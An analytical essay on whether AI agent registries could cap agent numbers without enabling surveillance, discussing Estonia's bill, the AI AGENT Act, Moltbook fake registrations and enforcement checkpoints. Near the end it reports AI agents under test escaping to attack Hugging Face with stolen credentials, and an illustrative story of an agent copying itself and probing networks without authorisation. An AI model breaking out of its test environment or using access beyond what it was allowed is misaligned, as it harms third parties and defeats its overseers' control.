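# Surveillance and Power-Concentration Risks of Comprehensive AI Agent Registries

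## What AI agent registries are and why one might be used to limit numbers

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks with some independence, usually on someone's behalf. It might sort email, compare phone contracts, draft a tax declaration or buy things. An AI agent registry is a record of such agents that people and companies can consult before dealing with one. In the past few years, legal scholars, legislators and at least one government have proposed registries, mostly so that people harmed by an agent can find out who is responsible for it. A registry could also be used to limit the number of agents, but this would require a far more complete record than other uses do, and would give whoever keeps it considerable knowledge and control.

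Suppose a woman wants to fly her family to Lisbon in April. She gives her agent the dates, a budget and a credit card number. The agent runs as five copies at once, each searching a different airline's website, and when one copy finds a good fare, it picks the seats and pays. The woman is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Each running copy is an instance, so for a few minutes she has one agent and five instances. The searching and buying are her delegated activity, the things she does through an agent.

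With a registry in place, the airline's website looks the agent up before selling the tickets. The registrar is the public or private body that adds, changes and removes entries. If the law requires the airline to look the agent up first, that requirement is called a counterparty check. The registrar can withdraw the agent's entry, perhaps after complaints of card fraud, which is called revocation. The airline and everyone else who checks will then turn the agent away. A cap is a limit on the number of agents, either in total or per holder. A government might allow ten million agents in the country, or three per resident. Under the second limit, the registrar would refuse to register a fourth agent for the woman. A cap has little effect unless the registry is comprehensive, meaning that it covers every agent in the jurisdiction, including her holiday booker.

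It is unclear whether someone running five instances of an agent has used one place under the cap or five. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for agents, notes that AI systems can copy, split, merge and swarm, and that a "single" agent is often already an ensemble of instances running on several models. If the cap ignored instances, one registered agent could do the work of a thousand, but a cap on instances would have to keep track of software that can start and stop copies of itself within seconds.

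### Why anyone would want a limit

Training a bookkeeper takes years, but a firm can copy a bookkeeping agent for almost nothing and then pay only for the computing. If its agent handles a small shop's accounts well, the firm could be running a thousand copies by the afternoon. The town's bookkeepers would lose their clients, even though each copy does lawful work for a client who asked for it. Displacement, in this sense, means people losing work, income or influence because agents take over their roles, without anyone attacking or robbing them.

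Ordinary liability law offers the bookkeepers little help, because there is no wrongful act to trace. Any harm they suffer comes from the total number of agents, so some people propose capping that number. Whether a cap is a good remedy is disputed. The agents that take the bookkeepers' clients also give shopkeepers cheaper bookkeeping, and a government could tax the gains or support the people who lose out without counting agents.

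Much of the present discussion goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), which defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper compares several ways of getting this information: identifiers that show which agent is taking part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents have done. It lists job displacement as a risk under "delayed and diffuse" impacts. Diffuse impacts are, roughly, those that are hard to see in any one case and show mainly in the aggregate. According to the paper, noticing them may take long-term tracking of how much people use agents, and for what, across many areas of life.

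This is an argument for measurement, and Chan and colleagues did not extend it to a cap. They did describe how agents can create sub-agents, which makes a cap hard to enforce. An agent can call copies of itself through an API, an interface programs use to send each other requests, or it can train or program a different agent. They noted that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

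The paper also discusses how its proposals could harm privacy and concentrate power, and it ranks them partly by how intrusive they are. It does not recommend adopting them immediately, and it calls for more work on reducing their harmful effects. It defines the deployer as the company that operates an agent and serves it to users. A deployer can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, but may choose not to collect or keep the inputs, out of respect for its users. A law that required logging for a registry would remove that choice.

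### Legibility

Governments have long used registration, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, places AI agents in that history. She defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, property or product be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in a jurisdiction. She uses the scholar James Scott's term "legibility" to describe what the state gains. A population is legible when officials can tell from their own records who is there, who owns what and who owes what, without relying on what neighbours know. Her examples include official maps of land plots made for taxation, and surnames, which the Qin dynasty in China began imposing in the fourth century BCE and which colonial powers later imposed to make administration easier.

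Hadfield sees legibility mainly as a benefit, since a government cannot regulate what it cannot see. She observes that the United States has no registration regime specifically for AI, while China already registers algorithms and chatbots. She argues for registering agents so that people know whom to take to court. For example, an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months might sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing, set prices and perhaps hire people. If a corporation failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could find a name and an address for legal papers in a public record, without hunting for the shareholders. Hadfield wants agents to have the same kind of public, durable and traceable identification. But under her separate proposal for the largest AI models, developers would make their disclosures only to the government.

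Hadfield's examples can also be read less favourably, since the Qin surnames and the tax maps served the people who kept the records, and the people in them had little say. There is also a precedent for using registers to limit numbers. Medieval guilds and chartered trading companies kept registers of who could practise a trade, and she describes the result as control over entry and a division of the wealth among the members and the ruler. Registration later became a means of punishment too, since a doctor or securities broker who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

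### Four aims

A registry can be used to find agents, trace harm, control access to markets, or limit the number of agents. In the holiday example, the airline could use a registry to learn that it is dealing with an agent and which one, and to reach the woman if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. If market access requires registration, an unregistered agent cannot buy a ticket. If the number of entries is capped, the woman may be unable to register her agent, even though neither of them has done anything wrong.

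These aims often occur together, but most current registry schemes are not steps towards a cap. The US Marine Corps does hope that its registry will lead to fewer agents. Estonia's bill would start with one registered agent per person, but as a precaution and with no stated aim of limiting numbers. Two American proposals, a Senate draft and an academic one, set no limit.

### Estonia's agent code

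Estonia has gone furthest towards a national scheme for ordinary people. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes". The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes them as a way for agents to act for people, companies or organisations within defined limits. An owner could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or making payments up to a set sum. The plan was meant partly to protect privacy, because without such limits a person may have to give an AI assistant access to all of their rights, services and data.

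The bill that followed is narrower. As the Daily Baltic reported in *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the code would be linked to a person and stored in a shared register, where authorities could check on whose behalf an agent is acting. The first version also covered companies and allowed several agents per person. The revised version lets only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government will see how that works before going further. Economy minister Liina Vahtras said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, rather than give agents identities of their own. This is a more modest purpose than the "digital identities" proposed in June.

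Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised the bill before its 12-day consultation ended, according to *The economy minister wants to speed up the AI agents law, critics urge caution* (2026), in the Russian-language business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did. The heaviest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told the broadcaster ERR that registration does not make an agent secure. He said an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, on a par with the national ID card. He warned that the security of the whole system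 could fall if people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection.

Estonia's data protection regulator doubted what an entry in the register could prove, as ComplexDiscovery noted in its coverage of *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system*. The doubt is reasonable, because an entry shows that a person once registered a code, but not that the software now presenting the code is that person's agent or that the person agreed to a particular purchase. Reason Reserve, a separate Estonian state project, may provide part of the answer. According to RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, it deals with how a public institution, as the service provider, verifies an agent's authority, allows the appropriate actions and keeps responsibility clear.

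On 12 November 2026, the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill that would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a unique agent code, as Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia's Code for AI*. To become law, the bill must also pass a vote in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament.

The bill would only weakly limit the number of agents. It allows one agent per individual, but this cap applies to registration codes, and according to the published descriptions, people can register a code but don't have to. A person could presumably register one agent and run others without codes. The bill is mainly meant to tie an agent's actions to a person. It is relevant to limits because any cap per person would depend on a link between agent and principal, which the bill would create for individuals.

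### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, would use registration to open markets. Its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. Users of platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have the right to appoint "1 or more" custodial user agents. These agents, which the user must expressly authorise, would deal with the platform on the user's behalf to shop, post or change settings. The platform would have to give them access on fair terms.

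Under the AI AGENT Act, a provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, before its agent accesses a platform's interface. The FTC may initially accept the provider's own attestation, but it or a certification body it recognises must then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The FTC can deregister a provider if the provider or its agents breach their duties to users. Platforms may turn away agents from unregistered providers. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office says the rule is meant to keep out malicious apps posing as tools for users, and gives the quiz app from the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example.

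The draft sets no cap on the number of agents, and its registry could not support one because it lists providers, and a single entry might represent fifty million agents. The draft does let platforms set thresholds for the frequency and volume of an agent's requests and charge for use above them, but these thresholds are meant to limit traffic, such as from an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

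Registering only providers also protects most users, whose names need not appear in the register. However, the definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent on her own behalf, so someone who builds her own agent at home would have to register with a federal agency, while someone who subscribes to a company's agent would not. In both cases, records of what the agent does stay out of the registry. Agents must keep these records and show them to the user on request, and the user can have them deleted. Agents may not use the data for advertising or behavioural profiling. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects these duties to strain business models that depend on profiling and to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

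### A voluntary registry and a military one

Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, proposes a registry that people would join because it pays. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, models it on the way the law creates companies, with three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier and so makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration turns the agent into a legal object with defined attributes and gives those behind it legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive.
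- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money pledged in advance against claims, and a Ricardian contract, a legal agreement that software can read as well as people, for settling disputes.

The registry would run on a blockchain, and its information would let insurers price the risks of agents. Werbach expects the arrangement to sustain itself without government mandates. His concern is accountability, and he does not propose limiting the number of agents. A voluntary registry could not limit it, because an agent turned away from a full registry would operate without an entry and forgo the benefits.

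The Marine Corps wants fewer AI agents, for reasons unrelated to displacement. Christopher Clark, its AI lead, told GovCIO Media & Research that a registry would ideally "reduce the number of agents that are out there" and show who has which agents and who is using them (*Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*). Shadow AI means tools that staff adopt or build without approval. Marines who previously couldn't write such software now build agents that go through their email, and these agents can access everything their owners can. Clark hoped that hackathon participants would help create the registry and that the Corps could start using it by the end of the year.

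Even here, Clark has only expressed hope for a reduction, with no published figure. The Marine Corps is also an unusually easy setting because it controls its own networks and can give its members orders about what runs on them, and a Marine has no strong claim to run private agents on a military system. A government that wanted to count a whole population's agents would have to deal with people's own devices, servers abroad, and activities such as reading, writing and banking, in which people have a claim to be left alone.

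### From access to limits

No scheme described here covers every agent in a country, and a comprehensive registry with a cap remains hypothetical, but existing proposals already include the means to enforce one. Hadfield would require anyone who transacts with an agent to verify its registration. This would make registration what she calls an "off-switch", since an agent would lose most of its economic value once the registrar revoked its entry. She intends this for agents that have broken the law or that fail to meet standards for how developers train them. But a registrar that can refuse an entry because an agent is unsafe can also refuse one because there are already enough agents, or because of who is applying. Adding a cap would take only a small legal change, but the registrar would need to know much more, since it would have to be sure that nobody was running unregistered agents or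 holding more than their share under several names.

Could a registry meet those demands and enforce a limit on the number of agents without giving the state or the registrar the means to watch and control what people do through their agents?

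## What a registry must record in order to enforce a limit

To enforce a cap on AI agents, a registrar needs:

- a unit to count, such as a running instance or a permit
- proof that the count leaves nothing out and includes nothing twice
- a link between each unit and the holder of the allowance, if the cap is per holder
- a way to know that an agent has stopped, so that another can take its place
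- a way to refuse the next agent when no places remain.

A car park with 300 spaces works in much the same way. The operator counts cars in and out, and keeps the barrier at every entrance down while 300 are inside. The operator doesn't need to know who the drivers are or where they are going. But the car park needs a fence, because the count will be wrong if people can drive in across the grass. A registrar would find it much harder to prevent uncounted agents, since people can run them on their own computers or on servers abroad.

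### A total cap and a cap per holder

A registrar can enforce a national limit of ten million agents by issuing numbered permits, without asking for a single name. To enforce a limit of three agents per resident, the registrar has to recognise an applicant who already has three. Even then, the registrar only has to know that the applicant is the same person as before, and some cryptographic permits can prove this while hiding who the person is.

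A total cap therefore intrudes less on privacy, but it doesn't determine who gets the permits. If the registrar grants them in order of application, one firm could apply for all ten million at once. An auction would favour the richest bidders, who may well be the firms whose agents displace the most people. A government that introduced a cap because of displacement would probably want to spread the permits among many holders, which would require a limit per holder and some link between permits and persons.

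### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. Someone taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up their slow home internet, and a Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on a different company's model. Small, cheap Qwen agents probe the router and look for nearby access points, and the Alexa that runs the house joins in. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection.

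It is hard to say how many AI agents took part. The original Claude and its copies could be eighteen agents, because each has its own task and memory, or one, because they started out identical. The article lists six difficulties:

- Instances work in swarms.
- Agents that run on different companies' models work together as one team.
- An agent's parts can change one by one until nothing of the original is left.
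- Some instances last for seconds and others for years.
- A copy may take over only the model, or also its instructions and the conversation so far, and it is then unclear which copy is the original.
- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from the inside, so observers have to guess them from its behaviour.

Only some of these difficulties matter much for a cap. A registrar does not need to decide whether an agent is still the same agent after its model changes, as long as it counts as one agent before and after. Copying and short lifetimes matter a great deal because they change the number of agents, perhaps many times a minute. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who drew on a workshop about agent infrastructure, want identifiers that can follow agents as they fork, clone and merge, and that work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years.

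A broad legal definition can also lead to double counting. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties every AI system to a legal person. Its definition of an AI agent includes copies an agent makes of itself and systems of several agents acting together. This breadth is sensible for liability because it leaves few gaps. But a registry that used the definition to count agents would count a team of ten as eleven, since the team also qualifies as an agent.

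A registrar can avoid most of these puzzles by counting permits, which doesn't require deciding whether copies are "really" one agent. Suppose every instance needs a permit to run, and no two instances can use the same permit at once. The Claude agent and its seventeen copies then need eighteen permits to run at the same time, and a user with three permits can run only three of them at once.

This unit measures how many instances run at once, but displacement depends on how much work they do. A single instance could do one shop's accounts after another all night and take the clients of several bookkeepers, and on faster hardware it could take more. A limit on permits would still slow a large firm down, but a legislator couldn't tell from the number of permits how many jobs were at risk.

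### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two ways of identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity ties every action of an agent to a human principal, much as banks must tie payments to verified customers. In the story, the FBI could use it to find out who sent the agent that approved the connection. "Thick" identity tells the agents themselves apart by sorting the mass of models, copies and sub-agents into separate, lasting units, each with coherent goals. The article argues that the law will need thick identity too, because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. Courts would then have to influence agents directly, for example by seizing the money and computing power they need for their goals, and such a penalty does nothing if it falls on the wrong agent.

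A cap on the total number of permits or running instances does not require the registry to link them to people. A cap per holder requires a link from each permit to its holder, but not from each action to a person. If a woman with three permits uses an agent to book a flight to Lisbon, the registrar must know that she is using one of her permits, but does not need to know about the tickets. The registry would need information about agents' goals only if the law defined "agents" as separate actors with their own goals and limited their number, because an official would then have to judge whether, for example, seventeen copies of an agent share a goal.

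The article proposes the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. A national registry would record each A-corp, its owners and its public keys, which are codes that let others check a digital signature. The AI that holds the main key could give others limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and a shop or bank would check only that the permission was valid. Despite the article's title, the scheme does not involve counting AIs, and it works without anyone knowing how many an A-corp contains or what kind they are.

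This helps with liability but not with capping the number of agents, since a limit of one thousand A-corps would still allow a million bookkeeping agents inside them. Argentina could face the same problem. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create companies that are run entirely by AI agents and must carry "Automatizada" in their names, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. An official could count those companies without knowing how many agents they run.

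### One party posing as many

A cap per holder fails if one person can register as fifty holders. Computer scientists call this kind of false multiplicity, in which one party poses as many to get more than its share, a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it can overwhelm any process that relies on the number of agents as a signal.

Theory suggests that people will create false identities whenever it is cheap. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) models online communities whose members pay one another in tokens for services. Each false identity gives its owner another chance of being picked for paid work, so if false identities cost nothing, a member does best to create as many as possible, whatever the others do. Honest members are then picked less often, which gives them more reason to cheat. Even a modest cost can make an extra identity unprofitable.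 A registration fee for agents might therefore deter someone who wants a fourth agent for convenience, but it is unlikely to deter a firm whose extra agent would replace a salaried employee.

Registered accounts can far outnumber the independent parties behind them, as they did on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The site launched in late January 2026 and within days reported 1.5 million registered agents. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, the security firm that found the site's database open to anyone, only about 17,000 people owned these agents, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

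The average of 88 agents per owner is heavily skewed. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he could register a million agents in minutes, as Nolan reported in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (2026). He also posted that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. If the reported total included those accounts, he accounted for a third of it, and the other owners had about 59 agents each.

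The 17,000 owners may not be 17,000 people either. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) identified 18,651 accounts on the social network X that owned Moltbook agents. About 31% had no followers, and another 7% had handles typical of automated sign-ups. Some of the accounts without followers surely belonged to real people who rarely use X, but one person could also have opened dozens of them.

Shared operators are also hard to find afterwards. Li looked for agents with serial names, such as "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2", and found that 31% of the early agents belonged to groups of three or more. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) used four signs, including duplicate posts and matching hours of activity, and found at least one of them in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. Li also traced about a third of all comments to four accounts, which often commented on the same post within seconds of each other. The timing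 suggested a single operator, but the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so there may have been several operators. A registrar who refused permits on evidence like this would make many mistakes.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a Meta executive described the purchase internally as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), with data up to 29 March, could not establish which of 175,036 agents acted on their own and which were controlled by people, because the site did not verify this. Even if a registry reliably linked each agent to an account, it would not show that two accounts belonged to two people.

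To enforce a cap per holder, the registrar would have to check at registration that each applicant is a distinct person, perhaps against a population register. Companies would need a separate rule, since one person can own many. The check would also miss a firm that paid a thousand residents to use their spare permits, because each resident is a distinct person.

### Knowing when an agent has stopped

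*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the 1.5 million agents listed on Moltbook, a social network, had posted or commented, or 12%. Li picked out 629 early accounts whose regular timing suggested that they ran without human help, and 474 of them later became inactive. If a registry capped the number of agents, each abandoned account would take up a place that someone else could use.

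Letting permits expire unless holders renew them is simpler than requiring holders to report when an agent stops. Agents crash, people forget to report, and anyone who expects permits to become scarce has a reason not to. When a permit expires, the registrar can issue a new one in its place without needing a report.

How much a registrar must record depends heavily on the unit it registers. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, each person has five agents running at any moment and starts 200 short-lived instances a day to fill those five places, with instances lasting at most 36 minutes on average. A registrar who registers every instance makes 200,000 entries a day, or 73 million a year. A registrar who counts live permits needs at most 5,000 entries, however often the instances change. Both can enforce a limit of five agents per person, but the first also creates a daily record of when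 everyone uses agents.

Expiry dates can bring back some of that timetable. If permits last an hour, the town's agents renew them 120,000 times a day, or about 44 million times a year. The registrar can overwrite the old expiry date each time and still have only 5,000 entries, or it can keep every renewal and have a log more than half as long as the register of instances. Permits that last a day cut renewals to 1.8 million a year, but a stopped agent can then keep a place occupied until the next day. A law on permits would therefore have to state what the registrar must delete as well as what it may collect.

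### Which records serve which purpose

Most proposed agent registries would record much more than a permit number because they have other aims. Hadfield and colleagues describe an "agent profile" that a business could consult before dealing with an agent. It would list the models the agent uses and their test results, the agent's provider and principal, its authority and, where relevant, its goals. A registrar could not use this information to determine how many agents are running, so a registry could be highly intrusive and still be unable to enforce a cap.

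The table compares six kinds of record. In it, "tracing" means finding out who is responsible for a harm, and "redress" means getting compensation for the harm or having it put right.

| Record | Counting | Tracing | Safety vetting | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop, or a permit with an expiry date | Needed | Helps to show which agents were running | Not needed | Useful as evidence |
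| Name of principal | Not needed for a total cap; a cap per holder needs proof of a distinct holder | Needed, but can stay sealed until something goes wrong | Needed only if users must qualify | Needed, with an address |
| Model | Not needed | Helps if the model was at fault | Needed | Needed for a claim against the developer |
| Instructions | Not needed | Sometimes helps | Often needed | Useful as evidence of fault |
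| Purpose | Needed only for a cap by occupation | Rarely helps | Needed, since the risk depends on the use | Rarely needed |
| Activity log | Not needed | Often needed | Useful once the agent is at work | Useful as evidence |

A registry needs far less information for counting than for tracing or vetting. How intrusive a capped registry becomes depends mainly on which other jobs legislators give it, and they could give several of those jobs to someone else. A safety body can vet a model once, at the developer, without learning who uses it. Activity logs can stay with the user or the provider, as they would under Senator Warner's draft. Legislators may still be tempted to put everything on one form, because once people have to register anyway, another field adds almost nothing to the government's costs.

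An agent's purpose is harder to leave out of the registry. A general cap of ten million agents would do little for bookkeepers if most of those agents did bookkeeping. To protect bookkeepers, a government would have to limit bookkeeping agents, and the registrar would have to know what each agent is for. Holders would have an obvious reason to register a bookkeeping agent as a holiday planner, and the registrar could catch them only by reading the agent's instructions or monitoring what it does. A cap aimed more closely at displacement therefore requires the registrar to find out more about what people use their agents to do.

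## How unregistered agents would be found and kept out

A cap on the number of agents works only if unregistered agents are rare or can't do much. If a registrar issues ten million permits and another thirty million agents run without them, the country has forty million agents, and the cap mainly restricts the people who applied. The main enforcement method aims to make unregistered agents useless, since few people would bother with an agent that no shop, bank or website will deal with.

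### The counterparty check

Hadfield takes the idea of a counterparty check from employment and banking. Employers face penalties if they hire people without checking their right to work in the country, and so do banks that open accounts for businesses without checking their registration. In addition to a duty to check agents, she proposes penalties for commercial buyers of AI models who fail to verify that a model is registered. The state would need fewer inspectors because companies would check one another. Foreign developers would also have to register if they wanted customers in the country.

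Suppose the woman from the earlier example books her flights to Lisbon under such a law, and each of her agent's five instances needs a permit. The cloud company that runs the instances checks all five permits before starting them, five airline websites each check one before showing fares, and the payment firm checks one before paying for the tickets. That makes 11 checks for one purchase. Each company will want proof of its checks in case an inspector asks, and the registrar can log every query, so the booking can leave 22 entries, including eight that concern airlines that sold her nothing.

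The workshop proposal from Hadfield and colleagues is milder because it makes checks optional. A shop could ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that it has an identifier, or ask for more, much as people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay cash. Letting each shop decide how much risk to take is reasonable when the aim is to trace harm, but it would not enforce a cap, because a shop has no reason of its own to turn away a customer's fourth agent. A cap would therefore need compulsory checks, even on small purchases where nobody is worried about fraud.

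### Untethered agents

Some agents may have no owner whom a court can reach. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026), Cowen and Pearson call an agent "untethered" if there is no meaningful way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. This can happen because someone releases the agent on purpose, because its owner dies or turns out to be a shell company with no money, or because the agent belongs to a chain of sub-agents too long to trace. As a thought experiment, Cowen and Pearson explore whether such agents would behave better if they had to hold money that they could lose. The idea depends on registration, which an untethered agent may ignore.

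Cowen and Pearson would enforce registration through everyone an agent depends on. They borrow a comparison from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who likens an unregistered agent to a stateless ship. In maritime law, she explains, a ship's lack of nationality is itself a ground for enforcement. She would presume an unregistered agent unlawful and let every provider refuse to serve it. Cowen and Pearson add that anyone who deals with such an agent could become liable for its conduct. They concede that an agent with a reason to evade these checks could probably do so, and that the checks would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

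In a reply, Broughel quotes this concession and calls it a standard result for any regulation. Know-your-customer rules, which require banks to check who owns an account, miss people with false identities and companies that exist only on paper, but nobody wants to abolish the rules for that reason. He would judge a scheme by whether it improves behaviour at the margin.

His argument works fairly well for a cap on large firms. A firm that runs a thousand bookkeeping agents has an address, clients and a bank account, so it can't easily go underground. Enforcing the cap against mostly law-abiding owners would therefore reach many of the agents that displace people. But a cap also creates evaders that simple registration would not, because it turns away owners who would gladly have registered. A tighter cap gives more people a reason to run an agent without a permit.

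Broughel also sets conditions for enforcement through intermediaries. In Operation Choke Point, which ran from 2013 to 2017, the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel thinks the technique was sound but the target was wrong. Such rules, in Broughel's view, should be made openly, through law, and address conduct that no one defends. A legislature could openly enact a cap on agents, but many people would defend a shopkeeper who exceeded it with an agent that only does the accounts.

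### Payment firms

Payment firms, websites, cloud computing providers or people's own devices could check whether an agent has a permit. These options run roughly from least to most intrusive. Banks and card companies already know who their customers are and whom they pay, so a permit check would tell them little more than which payments an agent made. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of transactions agents can make and setting up procedures to freeze accounts linked to rogue agents.

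Payment checks would reach the agent that books flights but would largely miss the one that does bookkeeping, because it may never pay anybody. Its owner invoices the client, and the bank sees an ordinary payment for bookkeeping. Agents can also work through people. Cowen and Pearson point out that an agent able to pay someone to buy hardware could presumably pay someone to open an account.

Cryptocurrency leaves another gap. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on ordinary payments could push agents towards it. They consider identity checks across the economy onerous and hard to apply uniformly, and suggest that developers start by training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it.

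Broughel proposes a small fee on each agent transaction, which payment and computing companies would collect. The fee would cost an ordinary user almost nothing but make abuse on a massive scale too expensive. A government could charge it without counting agents, but a fee on payments would hardly affect a bookkeeping agent that makes no payments.

### Websites

Websites deal with many agents that search, read and write without paying for anything. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%.

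Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would give registered agents a separate way to access large platforms. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported that it was pending before the Senate commerce committee. The firm also noted that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and visit a platform as if they were the user.

That omission would matter a great deal for a cap. If only agents have to show a permit, an unregistered agent's best strategy is to pass as a person. A website could prevent this only by requiring every visitor to prove that they are either human or a registered agent, so someone who has never used an agent might have to show a credential before reading about an illness. Cowen and Pearson argue more generally that rules for agents are hard to enforce unless they also apply to people, and Hadfield and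 colleagues acknowledge that proving one is human can be a burden.

The website's operator would also store each visitor's permit number or credential with a record of what that visitor searched for, read and wrote, most of which a payment firm never sees. The check would still miss a bookkeeping agent that works on files stored on its owner's computer.

### Cloud computing providers

Cowen and Pearson consider computing power the clearest place to start, because no agent can run without it. If cloud companies served only agents with permits, the check would cover agents whatever they did, even a bookkeeping agent that pays nobody and visits no websites. They expect this to work as long as a few large firms own most of the computing power on the market. It would miss agents that use stolen credentials, rent from providers that don't comply (some of them abroad), or run on their owners' own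 machines.

What a provider learns depends on what it sells. A company that rents out computing power knows who the customer is and how much they use, but it can't tell from the bill whether they are running three agents, a weather simulation or an online shop. To count agents, it would have to examine its customers' programs. A company that runs the AI model itself already processes every request, so it could count agents more easily, but it also handles the woman's travel dates and any letters her agent drafts. Hadfield suggests that buyers may need to verify a model's registration each time they call it. If agents' permits worked that way, the checks would create a minute-by-minute record of when each agent was working.

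### People's own devices

Some developers release "open-weight" models, publishing the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download such a model and run it without going through a company. Cowen and Pearson give the example of OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people can run on their own machines with any model they like. If the model also runs on the user's machine and the agent works only on files stored there, no seller, website or cloud company can check it. Hadfield leaves open whether even a business should have to check the registration of an open-weight model it downloads for internal use.

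If an agent runs on its owner's computer and involves no dealings with a company, a registrar could find it only by examining the computer, through compulsory monitoring software or inspection. Officials can't tell in advance which computers run agents, so they would have to monitor all of them, including those of people who have no agents. The other checks rely on dealings between a person and a company, which the company would usually have some record of anyway. Monitoring computers would reach private letters, medical records and drafts that the owner never sent to anyone, and it might find very few agents that the other checks miss.

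A government could leave homes alone and audit only the computers of businesses, much as tax inspectors audit their books. These audits would catch a bookkeeping firm that used unregistered agents, but they would miss a shopkeeper who used one on her own laptop at home to do her accounts, and the town's bookkeeper would still lose her as a client.

People can also have good reasons to keep an AI model on their own machines. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was attacked in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. They switched to an open-weight model on the company's own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside its systems.

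### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and the case gives some evidence of how investigators can trace agents without a registry. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but when they announced it on 16 July, neither they nor OpenAI knew which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

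OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records on 20 July and linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an internal alert the day before, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account that the agents had used for storage at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later used transcripts from OpenAI to identify about 700 agents that had taken part.

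An agent registry would probably have helped little. OpenAI was running these agents in a closed test and did not intend them to reach the internet, so it might not have registered them. The agents got in with other people's credentials and were unlikely to present permits voluntarily. A compulsory permit check might have slowed them down, but agents that can find and use stolen credentials might also find and use stolen permits. A directory showing which company runs which server, with an emergency contact, might have been more useful, since an OpenAI server name turned up in Hugging Face's evidence. It would not need to list agents or principals.

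The tracing worked because both companies kept detailed logs and OpenAI came forward. Hadfield and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could cover their tracks. But such an operator would also avoid registering or register under a false name, so a registry might hold no useful entry to trace.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states are legally restricting the more intrusive checks. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Legislators based this on the rights to property and free expression. In the preamble, they also acknowledged that industry leaders see high risks to public health and safety in some uses of powerful computing.

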